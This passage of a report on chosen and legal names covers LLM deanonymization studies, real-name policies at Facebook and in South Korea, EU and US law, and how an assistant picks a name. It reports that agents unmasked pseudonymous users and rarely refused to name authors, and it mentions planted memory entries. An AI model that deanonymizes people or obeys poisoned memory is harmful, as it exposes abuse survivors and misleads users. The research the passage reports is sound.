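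### Linking a pseudonym to a person without a leaked name

A pseudonym gives less protection than it did a few years ago, even if no product leaks a name, because language models can sometimes identify the person behind it from their writing alone.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents with web access on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their real identities. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, the agents correctly identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases, at a cost of between $1 and $4 per profile. A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but few would have spent hours on an ordinary person. In a separate test of matching forum accounts to professional profiles, the researchers' system found 45% of the true matches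 at a setting where 99% of its answers were right, compared with 0.1% for an older method.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were probably much easier to find than someone in hiding, because they had linked their accounts to their real names. A more realistic test used published interviews with scientists whose names had been removed. The agents appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers could not fully verify the matches. The researchers count abuse survivors among the people most at risk.

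Newer models can sometimes name a writer from one text, without web access. In April, the journalist Kelsey Piper found that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised her from unpublished passages of 150 words (Semafor, *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult*, 2026). In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), posted in December, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference. It also gave the right username for 31% of Reddit comments. A username links a comment to an account, but it is not a legal name and does not necessarily identify the account's owner.

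Success in identifying a writer depended heavily on how much the person had already published. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, and 2% of comments by people with none. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised none of the 91 stories by authors unfamiliar to it. A survivor who writes little in public is therefore at less risk of being identified this way than a novelist or someone with years of posts under one pseudonym.

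An abuser also already has a suspect, perhaps only one, which is an advantage that these tests mostly left out. He knows how she writes, where she worked and what her sister is called, so he only has to decide whether a particular account is hers. Neither team tested that, but Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2's accuracy on a sample of the conference reviews rose from 55% to 76% when they narrowed the candidates to a list of 3,672 possible reviewers.

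Defences are weak so far. Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refused to name an author, and that rewriting a text with AI only partly helped. Deleting old posts does not remove them from models already trained on them. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) describes a more successful method, which rewrites posts based on the account's whole history and made that history harder to link to its author. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block this kind of search, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or ranking. An assistant should therefore not promise Maya that a pseudonym will keep her from being found, and if it rewrites her posts to disguise her style, it still has to keep the name Daniel Reyes out of the file's author field.

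## What happened when platforms and governments required real names

Google, Facebook and the South Korean government tried to make people use or prove their real names online, hoping this would improve their behavior. Anonymous comments tend to be ruder, but it is much less clear that the rules reduced abuse. Facebook's rule also gave hostile users an easy way to get other people suspended. Platforms can achieve most of what supporters of these rules wanted without showing anyone's legal name to the public.

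### The case for real names

People are usually more careful about what they say when others can hold them to it. Someone who posts an insult under their real name risks having to answer for it to their manager or family, whereas a person using a made-up name can drop it and make up another. *Deliberation and Identity Rules* (Moore, Fredheim and colleagues, 2020) quotes Randi Zuckerberg, then Facebook's marketing director, who said in 2011 that "anonymity on the internet has to go away" because people behave much better under their real names.

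Supporters also hoped to stop fraud and impersonation. Associations Now's *Nameless Coalition Targets Facebook’s Real-Name Policy* reports that a Facebook representative told The Washington Post that authentic names helped the company find accounts set up for those purposes. In a 2014 statement, Facebook's chief product officer, Chris Cox, called the policy the company's main way of protecting users from real harm. Metro Weekly's *Facebook offers apology to drag community for “real name” and identification policy* includes the full statement.

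The evidence that anonymous comments are ruder is fairly strong. Santana compared US newspaper sites that did and did not allow anonymous comments, and classed 53% of the anonymous comments as uncivil, against 29% of the others. Rowe found more incivility on The Washington Post's website, where readers could be anonymous, than on its Facebook page. Moore and colleagues list several other studies with similar findings. But these studies compare different groups of people, and people who want to insult strangers will probably pick a site where they can do it anonymously.

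Forums that check identity also tend to attract fewer comments, and some of the lost comments may be valuable. The economist Timur Kuran argued that people who fear disapproval misstate their views in public, so that minority opinions weaken or disappear. Anonymity lets these people say what they think.

### The Google+ and Facebook suspensions

Google launched its social network Google+ in 2011 with a rule that people must use the name they commonly went by. It suspended users whose names looked false, including some who had used the same pseudonym for years, and the dispute became known as the "nymwars". *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012) described Google+ as nudging people towards their real names although some preferred pseudonyms. Google dropped its restrictions on names in July 2014.

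Facebook kept its own real-name rule and was in serious trouble two months later. One user reported several hundred accounts as fake, many of them belonging to drag performers and transgender people. Facebook asked the owners to prove their names and deleted accounts that broke the rule, according to the BBC's *Facebook apologises to drag queens over real name use*.

Cox apologised on 1 October. He said his staff had missed the pattern because Facebook handled several hundred thousand reports of fake names every week, and 99% of them concerned "bad actors doing bad things". He gave no source for the 99% figure. Even if it was right, the other 1% would have been thousands of reports a week against people who had done nothing wrong.

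He also said that Facebook had never required legal names, only the name a person used in real life, so the performer Sister Roma could use that name. Facebook's checks did not fit that rule well. It accepted a library card, a gym membership or a piece of mail as proof, but a performer known throughout San Francisco as Sister Roma might have none of these in that name.

On the day it apologised, Facebook met a group of organisations whose letter the Transgender Law Center (2014) published. In the letter, they pointed out that many other people needed a chosen name, including immigrants who used an anglicised name, members of religious orders, and teachers, therapists and judges who had personal reasons. They asked Facebook to stop demanding identification and to give suspended users a clear way to appeal. Facebook agreed to change how it enforced the policy but did not abandon it.

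### Malicious reports and the 2015 coalition letter

A year later, users could still report a name without giving evidence, and there was no limit on how many reports they filed or how quickly. A single report could lock someone out indefinitely. According to EFF, government supporters in Vietnam organised mass reports against political activists, and feminists in India faced a similar campaign. The rule also affected Native Americans, people with traditional Irish or Scottish names, Catholic clergy and some of Facebook's own employees.

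Associations Now repeats an account from the digital rights group Access about several Vietnamese writers and activists who used pen names, including a mother campaigning for the release of her two imprisoned sons. After a wave of reports, Facebook asked them all for documents, and in several cases it changed their profiles to their legal names without telling them first. It reportedly did much the same to some abuse survivors.

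The Nameless Coalition, which drafted the October 2015 letter to Facebook, said it would prefer the company to drop the policy altogether. In the meantime, it made five smaller demands. It asked Facebook to allow pseudonyms where a person's everyday name would put them in danger or local law protected the use of pseudonyms. It also asked Facebook to make people who reported a name support the claim with evidence, and to let the people they reported confirm their identity without government documents. The last two demands were that Facebook explain how it stored those documents and who could see them, and that it offer a proper appeal with a chance to speak to an employee.

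Facebook's Alex Schultz replied on 30 October. Snyder (2015) reported that he repeated the argument about accountability and promised changes for December. Schultz also promised that Facebook would encrypt stored identity documents "going forward". Global Voices' *Facebook Vows to Improve Real Name Policy* (2015) took this to mean that the company had not encrypted them before.

The December changes met some of the demands. Osofsky and Gage (2015), in *Community Support FYI*, announced that people who reported a name would have to explain why, and that people asked to verify their name could describe special circumstances such as a risk to their safety. Facebook had also widened the range of documents it accepted and begun giving people seven days to respond before they lost access. The new tools were a limited test in the United States. Facebook still did not generally accept pseudonyms,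 and Osofsky and Gage wrote that the policy itself "is not changing".

By July 2016, Facebook's published name rules were contradictory. Facebook told users to go by the name their friends called them in everyday life, but it also said this name should appear on an identity document or another document from a list. Maya, whose bank card is in the name Daniel Reyes, could easily meet the first condition and fail the second.

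### Facebook's rule today

Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* policy still requires each person to have one Facebook account under the name they go by in everyday life. Meta says it will ask for more information before it restricts or disables an account over a name. It also lets people list a chosen, maiden or professional name as an extra name. That suits someone who is happy for friends to know both names, but it would not help someone who needs to keep them separate.

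Meta has since loosened the rule inside Facebook Groups. Members can post under a nickname and a separate picture if the group's administrators allow it, according to Engadget's *Meta is bringing usernames to Facebook Groups*. Other members can see the nickname's recent posts, but only Meta and the administrators can see the profile behind it, as Gulf News' *With nickname posting, users are given a forum-style identity option* explained in November 2025. A survivor therefore has reason to consider carefully who runs the group. Meta warns that using the same nickname in several groups makes it easier to connect with the main profile, according to BetaNews' *Facebook introduces new nickname option when posting in Groups*.

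In 2023 Facebook began to let people create additional profiles, for example to separate work from friends. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Facebook shelves additional profile option* that Meta will permanently delete these profiles after 14 December 2026. Users will keep their main profile, where the everyday-name rule applies.

### South Korea's verification law

South Korea's real-name policy differed from Facebook's in that people had to verify their identity, but websites did not have to display their names. Most sites let people post under a nickname. After false rumours and defamation spread during the 2002 presidential election, the country passed a law requiring people to verify their identity before posting on election forums. In July 2007 it extended this requirement to every website with more than 300,000 daily visitors, and in 2009 to those with more than 100,000, which raised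 the number of sites covered from 37 to 153. Users verified their identity with their resident registration number, a national identity number.

Cho and Kim studied two political forums before and after the 2007 extension, one that showed nicknames and one that had always shown real names. They searched posts for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions, such as a vulgar nickname for the president, and compared the results with those from the same months of 2006.

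On the nickname forum, the share of postings with a swear word fell from 5.2% in the 60 days before the law to 3.7% in the 60 days after it. Over the same period in 2006, it rose from 6.0% to 6.7%. The share of slanderous postings also fell, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the paper reports a fall from 31% to 23%, while its own posting counts imply about 28% after the law. On the real-name forum, the swearing rate was 4.7% both before and after.

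This is some evidence in favour of verification, but the explanation is not obvious. Most large South Korean websites already checked identity at sign-up, so existing members had nothing new to do. They may have become more careful because of publicity about the law, or because they realised the police could trace them. Online libel could bring a prison sentence of up to three years.

The results for individual users are less clear. Cho and Kim followed 199 people who had sworn on the nickname forum in the month before the law, and 32% of them swore again in the month after, compared with 30% in the 2006 comparison group. People who posted only once a month became less likely to swear again, while the most frequent posters became more likely to. Yet in the forum-wide totals, the frequent posters had improved most. The forum may therefore have become more polite because different people were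 posting, rather than because the same people wrote differently.

Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, examined 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites during the two-week election campaign of April 2012. The government had already announced that it would repeal the law, and 21 of the sites had stopped verifying users. Abusive language appeared in 18.1% of comments on the sites that still verified users and 11.5% of comments on those that did not, the opposite of what the law's supporters had hoped.

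The higher rate of abuse on verifying sites doesn't show that verification makes people abusive. Only five sites still required it, and any of them might have had unusually angry readers. Nearly half of the comments on those five sites came from people who posted at least ten times in the fortnight, compared with about a fifth elsewhere. Cho and Kwon still found more abuse on the verifying sites after matching people by how much they wrote, but they had to assume that which sites kept verifying was effectively random.

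The same study found that 10.7% of comments from people who signed in with a social media account were abusive, compared with 17.0% of comments from everyone else. A social media account often showed the commenter's photograph and linked to their profile, so readers could see more of who they were. But people chose whether to sign in this way, and those who plan to be abusive may be less inclined to do so.

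Critics of real-name rules often say that South Korea's law reduced malicious comments by only 0.9%. Press accounts usually trace this figure to the country's communications regulator, and it appears to mean a fall of 0.9 percentage points in the share of comments classed as malicious. A drop of that size would be large from a starting share of 3% but tiny from 50%, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the starting share. It also doesn't match Cho and Kim's results, so citing it as their finding would be a mistake.

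In August 2012 the Constitutional Court's eight judges unanimously struck down the law. *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012) reports their view that the law discouraged people from expressing dissent for fear of punishment. The court acknowledged that anonymity could have side effects but said it "should be strongly protected for its constitutional value." It also found no proof that the law had reduced libel or false rumours. Many South Koreans had avoided the law by moving to foreign services such as Google and Twitter. Observers thought security breaches had also influenced the judges, because sites that collected identity details had leaked the data of millions of people.

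A narrower version of the rule still requires public bodies to verify people who post on their online message boards, and the court upheld it by five votes to four in December 2022. Most of these boards cover matters of general interest and are open to everyone, which the majority thought called for more responsibility from users. The dissenting judges argued that anonymous speech needs the most protection in that kind of public space. Choi noted in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* that striking down a law takes six votes, so the dissenters needed two more.

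### The Huffington Post's three systems

The Huffington Post, a US news site, changed its rules for commenters twice in seven months. Moore and colleagues used the changes to compare three systems. They collected more than 45 million comments on over 50,000 articles between January 2013 and early 2015.

At first, people could comment under any name and easily open another account, and many used this freedom to provoke others. In December 2013 the site began to verify accounts through Facebook. Commenters could still use a pseudonym, but it was now a durable one, meaning it was harder to replace. In June 2014 the site moved its comments to Facebook's own system, which showed each person's Facebook name and picture and could post the comment to their Facebook page.

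Moore and colleagues measured how complex the comments were. Their software raised a comment's score for long words, explanatory words such as "because" and tentative words such as "perhaps", and lowered it for negations and expressions of certainty such as "absolutely". Earlier research had found that such scores track how well people justify their opinions. They do not measure politeness, so an insulting comment can score well if it is carefully reasoned.

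Comments were most complex under durable pseudonyms. Among 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change, the average complexity score rose by 0.24 points. The rise was modest, given that an earlier study of the Swiss parliament found a gap of 0.32 between government and opposition speakers. Because the same people were measured in both periods, the rise did not come merely from the worst users leaving. These people may still have improved because they had fewer trolls to answer, especially as one passage of the paper describes the Facebook check as a requirement for new users.

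After the move to Facebook, scores fell again. This is weaker evidence against real names than it looks, because the site had changed its whole commenting system, and people were now writing partly for friends and relatives who might see the comment on Facebook. Moore and colleagues could also follow only 8,805 people through the second change, all of whom had already been using their Facebook picture on the site. Some had probably been showing their Facebook name as well, in which case the change of system explains their lower scores better than the change of name does.

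### Verification, pseudonyms and public names

People arguing about real names often conflate three arrangements. A company can verify someone's identity without disclosing it, require them to keep the same pseudonym over time, or show their legal name to everyone. The table shows how far each arrangement would serve the aims of the people who wanted real names.

| Arrangement | What other users see | Aims it serves | Main weakness |
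|---|---|---|---|
| Verification held privately | Any name the person chooses | Makes fraud harder, limits duplicate accounts and lets the authorities trace serious abuse | The company holds sensitive data that thieves can steal |
| Durable pseudonym | The same name each time, often with a history | Makes people accountable to the community and lets moderators punish abuse | It does not tell a court or a bank who the person is |
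| Publicly shown legal name | The name on the person's documents | Makes people answerable to employers, family and acquaintances | It can expose people to anyone who wants to find them |

Showing legal names does little to prevent impersonation. Facebook did not ask for proof when someone opened an account, so an impostor could type in the victim's name. Checking identities makes impersonation harder, and a company can do that without publishing the names. South Korea's law worked this way, and its record on abuse is mixed.

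The usefulness of a check also depends on what it verifies. In July 2026 Meta launched Facebook Verified, a free badge for people who submit a video selfie. Smith (2026), in *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans*, describes it as an attempt to tackle scammers who use AI. Babbs and Stewardson (2026), in *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge*, point out that Meta appears to compare the selfie only with another image from the same user, and has published no limit on how many accounts one face can verify. They write for a group that campaigns for verification, so they aren't objecting to the idea itself. The badge may help to show that an account belongs to a living person, but it can't establish who that person is.

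The case for durable pseudonyms rests on reputation. A person who has spent three years becoming known as a helpful commenter under one name has a reputation to lose, and a moderator can take it away by banning the account. A ban matters much less to someone who can easily return under a new name. This works even if nobody outside the forum knows who the commenter is. The Huffington Post's results support the argument, although they come from one site and an indirect measure. The site also relied on Facebook to weed out fake accounts, so the results reflect durable pseudonyms combined with a private check, and pseudonyms alone might have had less effect.

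A company that runs an AI assistant can combine the same two arrangements for anything its users publish. A private chat has no audience to hold Maya to account, so the argument for public real names, even if correct, is no reason for the assistant to call her Daniel.

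## When the law requires a legal name and when it protects another

Before an assistant puts a name on a form, it needs to check whether a rule requires identification at that step or the organisation is only asking for a name. An airline has to match each passenger to an identity document, but a shop delivering a lamp only needs a name the courier can find beside the doorbell. The form's wording doesn't settle the question, because both may label the box "Full name", and "required" often means only that the box can't be left blank.

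Where a rule does exist, it usually covers one field or one document, so the greeting can still be "Hi Maya".

### Tasks that need a legal or record name

| Task | Name needed | Where a chosen name can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a bank account | The name the bank can verify, usually the legal name | Messages, the banking app and, at some banks, the card |
| Payroll and tax | The name the tax or social security office holds | Staff directory, email address, badge |
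| Flights | The name on the document the passenger will show | Messages about the trip, but not the passenger field |
| Prescriptions and patient matching | The name in the patient's record, with a second identifier such as a date of birth | A separate field that tells staff what to call the patient |
| Contracts | A name that identifies the party, which some documents require to be the legal name | Beside the legal name, if the person accepts the link |
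| Court filings | The parties' legal names, unless the court allows a pseudonym or initials | In the text, and when people address the party in court |

US rules require banks to collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account, and to check enough of this information to be reasonably sure who the customer is. These rules do not determine the name on the card. Since 2019, Mastercard has let banks print a chosen name on cards without a legal name change, while the bank keeps the verified name on file.

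The US tax form W-4 tells employees to check that their name matches their Social Security card, because otherwise they may not get credit for their earnings. The employer needs the name on the card for the authorities, but it can put a different one on Maya's badge.

The rules for flights are stricter. Airlines flying to, from or within the US must collect each passenger's full name as it appears on their identity document. If Maya's passport is in the name of Daniel Reyes and an assistant books her ticket as Maya, she may not be able to board. This mistake is over-deference, which here means using a chosen name where the task requires the legal or record name.

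Hospitals and pharmacies use names to match patients with the right treatment. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, expects staff to check at least two identifiers before giving a patient medicine. If a clinic sends a prescription for Maya to a pharmacy that has her on file as Daniel, the pharmacy's software may open a second record, which won't list her allergies. The prescription should carry the name in her record, though the receptionist can still call out "Maya" in the waiting room. A patient number reduces the risk. England's health service gives every patient one, but the United States has no national equivalent.

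In English and US law, a contract can generally bind someone who signs under an assumed name, provided they are not using it to deceive. The rules for mortgages and land transfers are stricter. In the EU, national law decides whether a contract is valid, but an electronic signature does not always need a legal name. The EU's rules, in a copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, define a signature certificate as one that confirms at least "the name or the pseudonym" of the signer. An assistant drafting a contract should not put both names in it just to be safe.

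A complaint in a US federal court must name all the parties, although judges sometimes allow a pseudonym when a person's need for privacy outweighs the public's interest in knowing who is suing. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in one case, giving it the fictitious name *Deldits* and referring to the claimant only as VP in the judgment.

### EU rules on accurate and necessary data

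*Deldits* is one of several recent cases about what organisations may record about a person. These cases rest largely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Its accuracy principle requires organisations to keep personal data correct and, where necessary, up to date. The right to rectification lets people have wrong data about themselves corrected without undue delay. The principle of data minimisation limits organisations to the data they need for a stated purpose.

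The minimisation case, *Mousse*, concerned the French railway company SNCF Connect, which made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying tickets online. Mousse, an association, complained to the French data protection authority, which rejected the complaint in 2021, and a French court then asked the CJEU for guidance. In January 2025, the CJEU ruled that a company can rely on its contract with a customer to justify processing data only if the data are "objectively indispensable" to carrying out that contract (CJEU, *GDPR and rail transport*, 2025). Addressing customers by gender in commercial messages did not meet that test, because the railway could use a greeting that suited everyone.

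The CJEU ruled that SNCF Connect could not rely on its legitimate interests, a separate legal ground, if it had not told customers what the interest was, if it used more data than strictly necessary, or if customers' rights outweighed its interest, particularly where there was a risk of discrimination.

VP, the claimant in *Deldits*, is an Iranian to whom Hungary granted refugee status in 2014 because of their transgender identity. Their medical certificates stated that they had been born female and had a male gender identity, but Hungary registered them as female. In 2022 VP asked for a correction, and the asylum authority refused because VP had not proved that they had undergone surgery.

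In March 2025 the CJEU decided that an authority keeping a public register must correct inaccurate data about gender identity. Whether the data are accurate depends on why the authority collected them. According to the CJEU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), if the purpose was to identify VP, the person registered, the entry would appear to refer to the gender VP lived in, not the one assigned at birth. Hungary's lack of a procedure for recognising a change of gender did not exempt it from the duty to correct the data. It could ask for reasonable evidence, such as a medical certificate, but never for proof of surgery.

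Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, has since read that judgment narrowly. A woman listed as male in the national personal data and address register relied on *Deldits* to request a correction. *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register* (Szabó, 2026) explains that the Kúria refused because the register copies its entry from the birth register, which records sex at birth. In the court's view, the entry was therefore accurate even though the woman lived as female. The Kúria distinguished the asylum register because it was a primary record of identity, not a copy. It also thought that officials could not add a new category of data unless a law authorised it.

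Szabó advised the woman's lawyer, and the decision was unpublished when he wrote, so this is one side's account. He objects that officials now use the address register to identify people, wherever its entries came from, and that the state could correct that register while leaving sex at birth in the birth register. Szabó has the better argument, because a register of people's current details seems much closer to the asylum register than to a birth certificate, though the CJEU's focus on purpose gave the Kúria some basis for its decision. He planned to take the case to Hungary's Constitutional Court.

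Another judgment from 2026, *Shipov*, concerned a Bulgarian citizen living in Italy as a woman, whose Bulgarian papers described her as male. The judgment relied on the right to move freely within the EU. In Szabó's summary, a country breaches that right if it leaves someone without a document that matches their gender and that they can use to identify themselves in another member state. He believes this makes the Kúria's position untenable. His conclusion may go too far, since the Hungarian claim was about a domestic register and data protection.

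### How far these cases reach names

*Mousse* was about titles, and *Deldits* and the Hungarian case were about gender entries, so none of them decided when an organisation must replace a name. But the GDPR does cover names, and in 2019 an appeal court in Brussels ordered a bank to spell a customer's name with its accent, rejecting the bank's argument that its old computer system could not store accents.

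The reasoning in *Deldits* suggests that the same name can be accurate in one field and inaccurate in another. If Maya's legal name is still Daniel Reyes, a tax record under that name is correct, but a field for what staff should call her is wrong if it still contains Daniel after she has asked for a correction. *Mousse* suggests that a company would struggle to justify requiring her legal name only to address her in newsletters. Both points are inferences, and a court might treat names differently, partly because companies have more reasons to need a name than a title.

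In *Mirin* (2024), the CJEU held that Romania had to recognise the new first name and gender that one of its citizens had lawfully obtained in the United Kingdom. The ruling helps people who have already completed a legal change elsewhere, but not someone who goes by Maya without having legally changed her name.

### Pseudonyms and the EU digital identity wallet

The European Union's digital identity regulation protects names that have no legal standing. Article 5 forbids banning pseudonyms that users choose for electronic transactions, except where EU or national law requires users to identify themselves. The regulation also requires every member state to provide a digital identity wallet, an app people can use to store official documents and prove facts about themselves. The wallet must be able to generate pseudonyms.

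Under Article 5b(9), a service that accepts the wallet may not refuse a pseudonym unless EU or national law requires it to identify the user. *EUDI Wallet*, from netzpolitik.org, gives the example of opening a bank account. If an AI company used the wallet for sign-ups and no law required it to identify its users, it would have to let Maya sign up under a pseudonym, even if its terms of service asked for a real name.

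In 2026 campaigners and the European Commission argued over whether this right would work in practice. Services must register with a national authority and list the data they plan to request. In March, nine organisations warned in epicenter.works' *Open letter concerning the fourth batch of eIDAS Implementing Acts* (2026) that the Commission's draft rules would let a service demand everyone's legal identity without giving a reason. They wanted each service to declare which law, if any, required it to identify people.

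The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) preferred the draft because it contained an article on how services should accept pseudonyms. But the EDPS (2026) also recommended that services state at registration whether users could use a pseudonym.

The European Commission said in its *Reply to the open letter of 10 March 2026* (2026) that Articles 5 and 5b(9) apply directly and need no further rules. In epicenter.works' *Rejoinder* (2026), the campaigners accepted that the right existed but feared that pseudonyms would become "practically unobtainable", because nobody had specified how services must offer them or how to check that they did. They asked that services state whether a demand for identity came from EU law, national law or only a contract. They also warned that, without technical standards for pseudonyms, it might be impossible to certify any wallet.

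The Commission's final regulation, adopted in July, gave the campaigners part of what they wanted. The European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1730 de la Comisión* (2026), the Spanish text of that regulation, requires every member state to arrange for registered services to receive certificates listing the data they may request. A wallet can then warn its user when a service asks for more. But the final text drops the draft's article on pseudonyms, and services don't have to declare whether they accept them. A certificate will therefore show that a service registered a request for legal names, but not that any law required it. Wallets also need not validate these certificates until 11 August 2028, according to iGrant.io's *eIDAS*, a software supplier's summary of a companion regulation.

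Few people can use any of this yet. Member states have until 24 December 2026 to provide a wallet, and Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reports that only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that a Latvian official said on 2 December that practically no country would meet the deadline. The two accounts don't quite agree, perhaps because the Commission was still working on certification, so a country could have released an app that did not yet count.

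### Chosen and former names in the UK and the US

In England and Wales, people can change their name simply by using a new one. They can show the passport office a deed poll, which is a signed declaration of the change. Most US states also recognise a change by use in principle, but banks and government offices usually want a court order or a marriage certificate. An old record is therefore weak evidence of someone's current legal name in either place.

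The UK kept the GDPR's rules on accuracy and rectification when it left the EU. The United States has no general federal equivalent, although Californians can ask many businesses to correct inaccurate data.

Some laws also punish people for disclosing someone's former gender or name. The UK's Gender Recognition Act can make it an offence for an employer or business to disclose the former gender of someone with a gender recognition certificate, if it learned this through its work. A person's former first name can easily reveal their former gender. The protection is narrow, since many trans people have no certificate. Germany's law on changing one's gender entry, in force since November 2024, restricts the disclosure of former first names more directly.

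A few US rules require organisations to use chosen names. New York City's human rights commission treats a deliberate or repeated refusal to use someone's chosen name as discrimination, whatever their identity documents show. Its guidance makes an exception where another law requires the legal name, for example when an employer checks that a new employee is allowed to work in the country. California forbids staff in long-term care homes from wilfully and repeatedly using the wrong name for a resident after being clearly told which name to use.

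Other states restrict chosen names, mainly for children. A 2023 Florida rule requires parents to complete a form before school staff use any alternative to a pupil's legal name. This includes nicknames, so a pupil named Robert needs the form for his teacher to call him Bob. A 2024 Idaho law bars school staff from knowingly calling a pupil by anything other than their legal name, or a version of it, without a parent's written permission. It also protects public employees who decline to use someone's chosen name.

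### Parents, pupils and schools

Parents who want schools to tell them about a new name argue that they are responsible for their child's upbringing and often know things about the child that a teacher does not. A new name at school may also be part of a social transition. The Cass Review, an independent review of gender services for young people in England, called social transition an active intervention that might affect a child's later development. A child in distress may need help that parents can't arrange if the school doesn't tell them.

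Those who want schools to keep a pupil's confidence reply that some parents will react with anger or violence, and that nobody can undo the disclosure. Much can depend on who learns a name, as it did for Skylar, the Swedish student who feared what would happen if her school found out. Pupils who expect the school to phone home may also tell no adult at all.

US courts have not settled whether a school may use one name with a pupil and another with the pupil's parents. In *Foote v. Ludlow*, a Massachusetts school did this at an 11-year-old's request, using the chosen name in class and the birth name with the parents. A federal appeals court ruled for the school in February 2025. In March 2026 the Supreme Court sided with parents in a similar California case, *Mirabelli v. Bonta*, letting a trial judge's order in their favour take effect while the case continued. That was an emergency ruling,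 but it makes the Massachusetts approach much riskier for schools.

The government's 2023 draft guidance for schools in England advised caution and said schools should involve parents except in rare cases where this would put the child at serious risk. The government has since produced newer guidance, and QueerAF's *Understand the LGBTQIA+ news* (2026) reports that evidence from the children's helpline Childline shows trans pupils being outed, misgendered and abused under it. This evidence suggests that the risk to pupils is real, but it does not show how common such treatment is, because QueerAF campaigns against the policy and children who call a helpline are likely to be those with problems.

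If a school's AI system uses the same name field for class lists and letters home, it could break a rule that requires the legal name or one that protects a chosen name, without anyone noticing.

### Compelled speech

Adults who object to using someone's chosen name sometimes say it forces them to express a belief they do not hold. A teacher who thinks sex cannot change may feel that calling a pupil by a new name endorses the opposite view. The US Constitution generally stops the government from making people declare beliefs they reject. The usual reply is that employers routinely tell staff how to address people. Refusing to use one pupil's name while using everyone else's also singles that pupil out.

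In several of the best-known US cases, the dispute was over pronouns, and using a name was the proposed compromise. Peter Vlaming, a French teacher in Virginia, used a transgender pupil's new name but would not use male pronouns, and lost his job. The state's supreme court revived his lawsuit in 2023. Nicholas Meriwether, a philosophy professor in Ohio, offered to call a transgender student by her surname. A federal appeals court allowed his free speech claim to proceed in 2021, and the university later settled.

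John Kluge, a music teacher in Indiana, objected on religious grounds to using transgender pupils' chosen names, even though those names matched the school's records. The school had updated its student database for transgender pupils whose parents and doctors supported the change, and it told staff to use the names listed there. It first let Kluge call every pupil by their surname, then withdrew the arrangement after complaints that it was hurting transgender pupils. Courts sided with the school more than once before an appeals court revived his case in 2025. His claim concerned religious accommodation at work, so it does not establish a general right to refuse a name.

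Other courts have upheld duties to use chosen names or pronouns. In November 2025, California's supreme court upheld the pronoun rule in the care home law, reversing a lower court that had found it unconstitutional. In the UK, David Mackereth, a doctor who assessed benefit claimants, lost an appeal in 2022 after refusing to use transgender people's pronouns. The tribunal accepted that the law protected his beliefs but found his employer's response justified.

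An AI assistant has no conscience for these laws to protect, although its developer might argue that the government cannot dictate what its product writes. Courts have barely considered this argument. In May 2025, early in a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The argument doesn't arise when a developer chooses to have its assistant write "Hi Maya", since nobody is compelling it. The developer's customers may have less freedom. A Florida school using the same assistant, for example, might need a form from a parent before the software could greet Robert as Bob.

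## Choosing the name for each use

An assistant can settle most conflicts between names by working through five questions in order before it writes one.

1. What will the name do here: address the person, name them to other people, identify them formally or find a record?
2. Who will see the output, now or later?
3. Does a rule require the legal or record name at this step?
4. What has the person most recently asked for, for this use and these readers?
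5. If doubt remains, would a mistake cost more than a question?

The order prevents some predictable mistakes. An assistant that starts from Maya's latest request may book her flight under a name that isn't on her passport. If it starts from the rule for tickets, it may greet her as Daniel Reyes in every message about the trip.

Baker and Green (2021), in *There Is No Such Thing as a “Legal Name”*, defend a similar default for US institutions, which they call the Preference Norm. Under this norm, people and institutions should address someone by the name that person prefers unless a binding legal requirement prevents it. If Hamish Baker's driving licence has the name Harriet on it, they should still call him Hamish. But the norm only covers how to address someone and doesn't settle which other readers may learn the name, so the question about readers comes before the one about requests.

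### Which request counts

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, is a workable starting point. Under the spec, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal authority if the two conflict, so "I'm Maya" overrides a nickname the user saved last year. Quoted text and tool results have no authority by default. If the assistant finds an email in the user's mailbox that opens "Dear Daniel", it has learned what somebody calls her, which may not be the name she wants.

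An AI should be more cautious about a new name in its memory if the person never gave that name in a chat. *CAPTURE* (2026) studies how an AI agent can tell a real change of preference from an entry someone planted in its memory, and it lets the agent ask the user for a fixed penalty. It makes sense for the AI to ask here too, before sharing the new name with anyone else.

When a person uses several names at once, their latest request is a poor guide to which name an assistant should use. Baker and Green give the example of a law professor who goes by her married name at her children's school, her maiden name at work and a pen name when she writes fiction. If an assistant always applied her latest request, it might sign a letter to the school with her pen name. It should apply each request only to the audience it was made for, until she makes a new request for that audience. If she invites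 her colleagues and the other parents to the same party, no earlier request covers that mixed audience, so the assistant should leave the signature for her to fill in.

Kukla and Lance (2023) argue in *Telling Gender* that someone who tells a trusted friend their gender in confidence asks something different of the listener than someone who tells the world. Similarly, if a user writes "I'm Maya" in a private chat, the assistant should call her Maya there, but the message is only weak evidence of what she wants her colleagues to see. Nico, the Swedish student who had told only his teachers and close friends, might have introduced himself to an assistant the same way.

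### Leaving the name out, and asking for it

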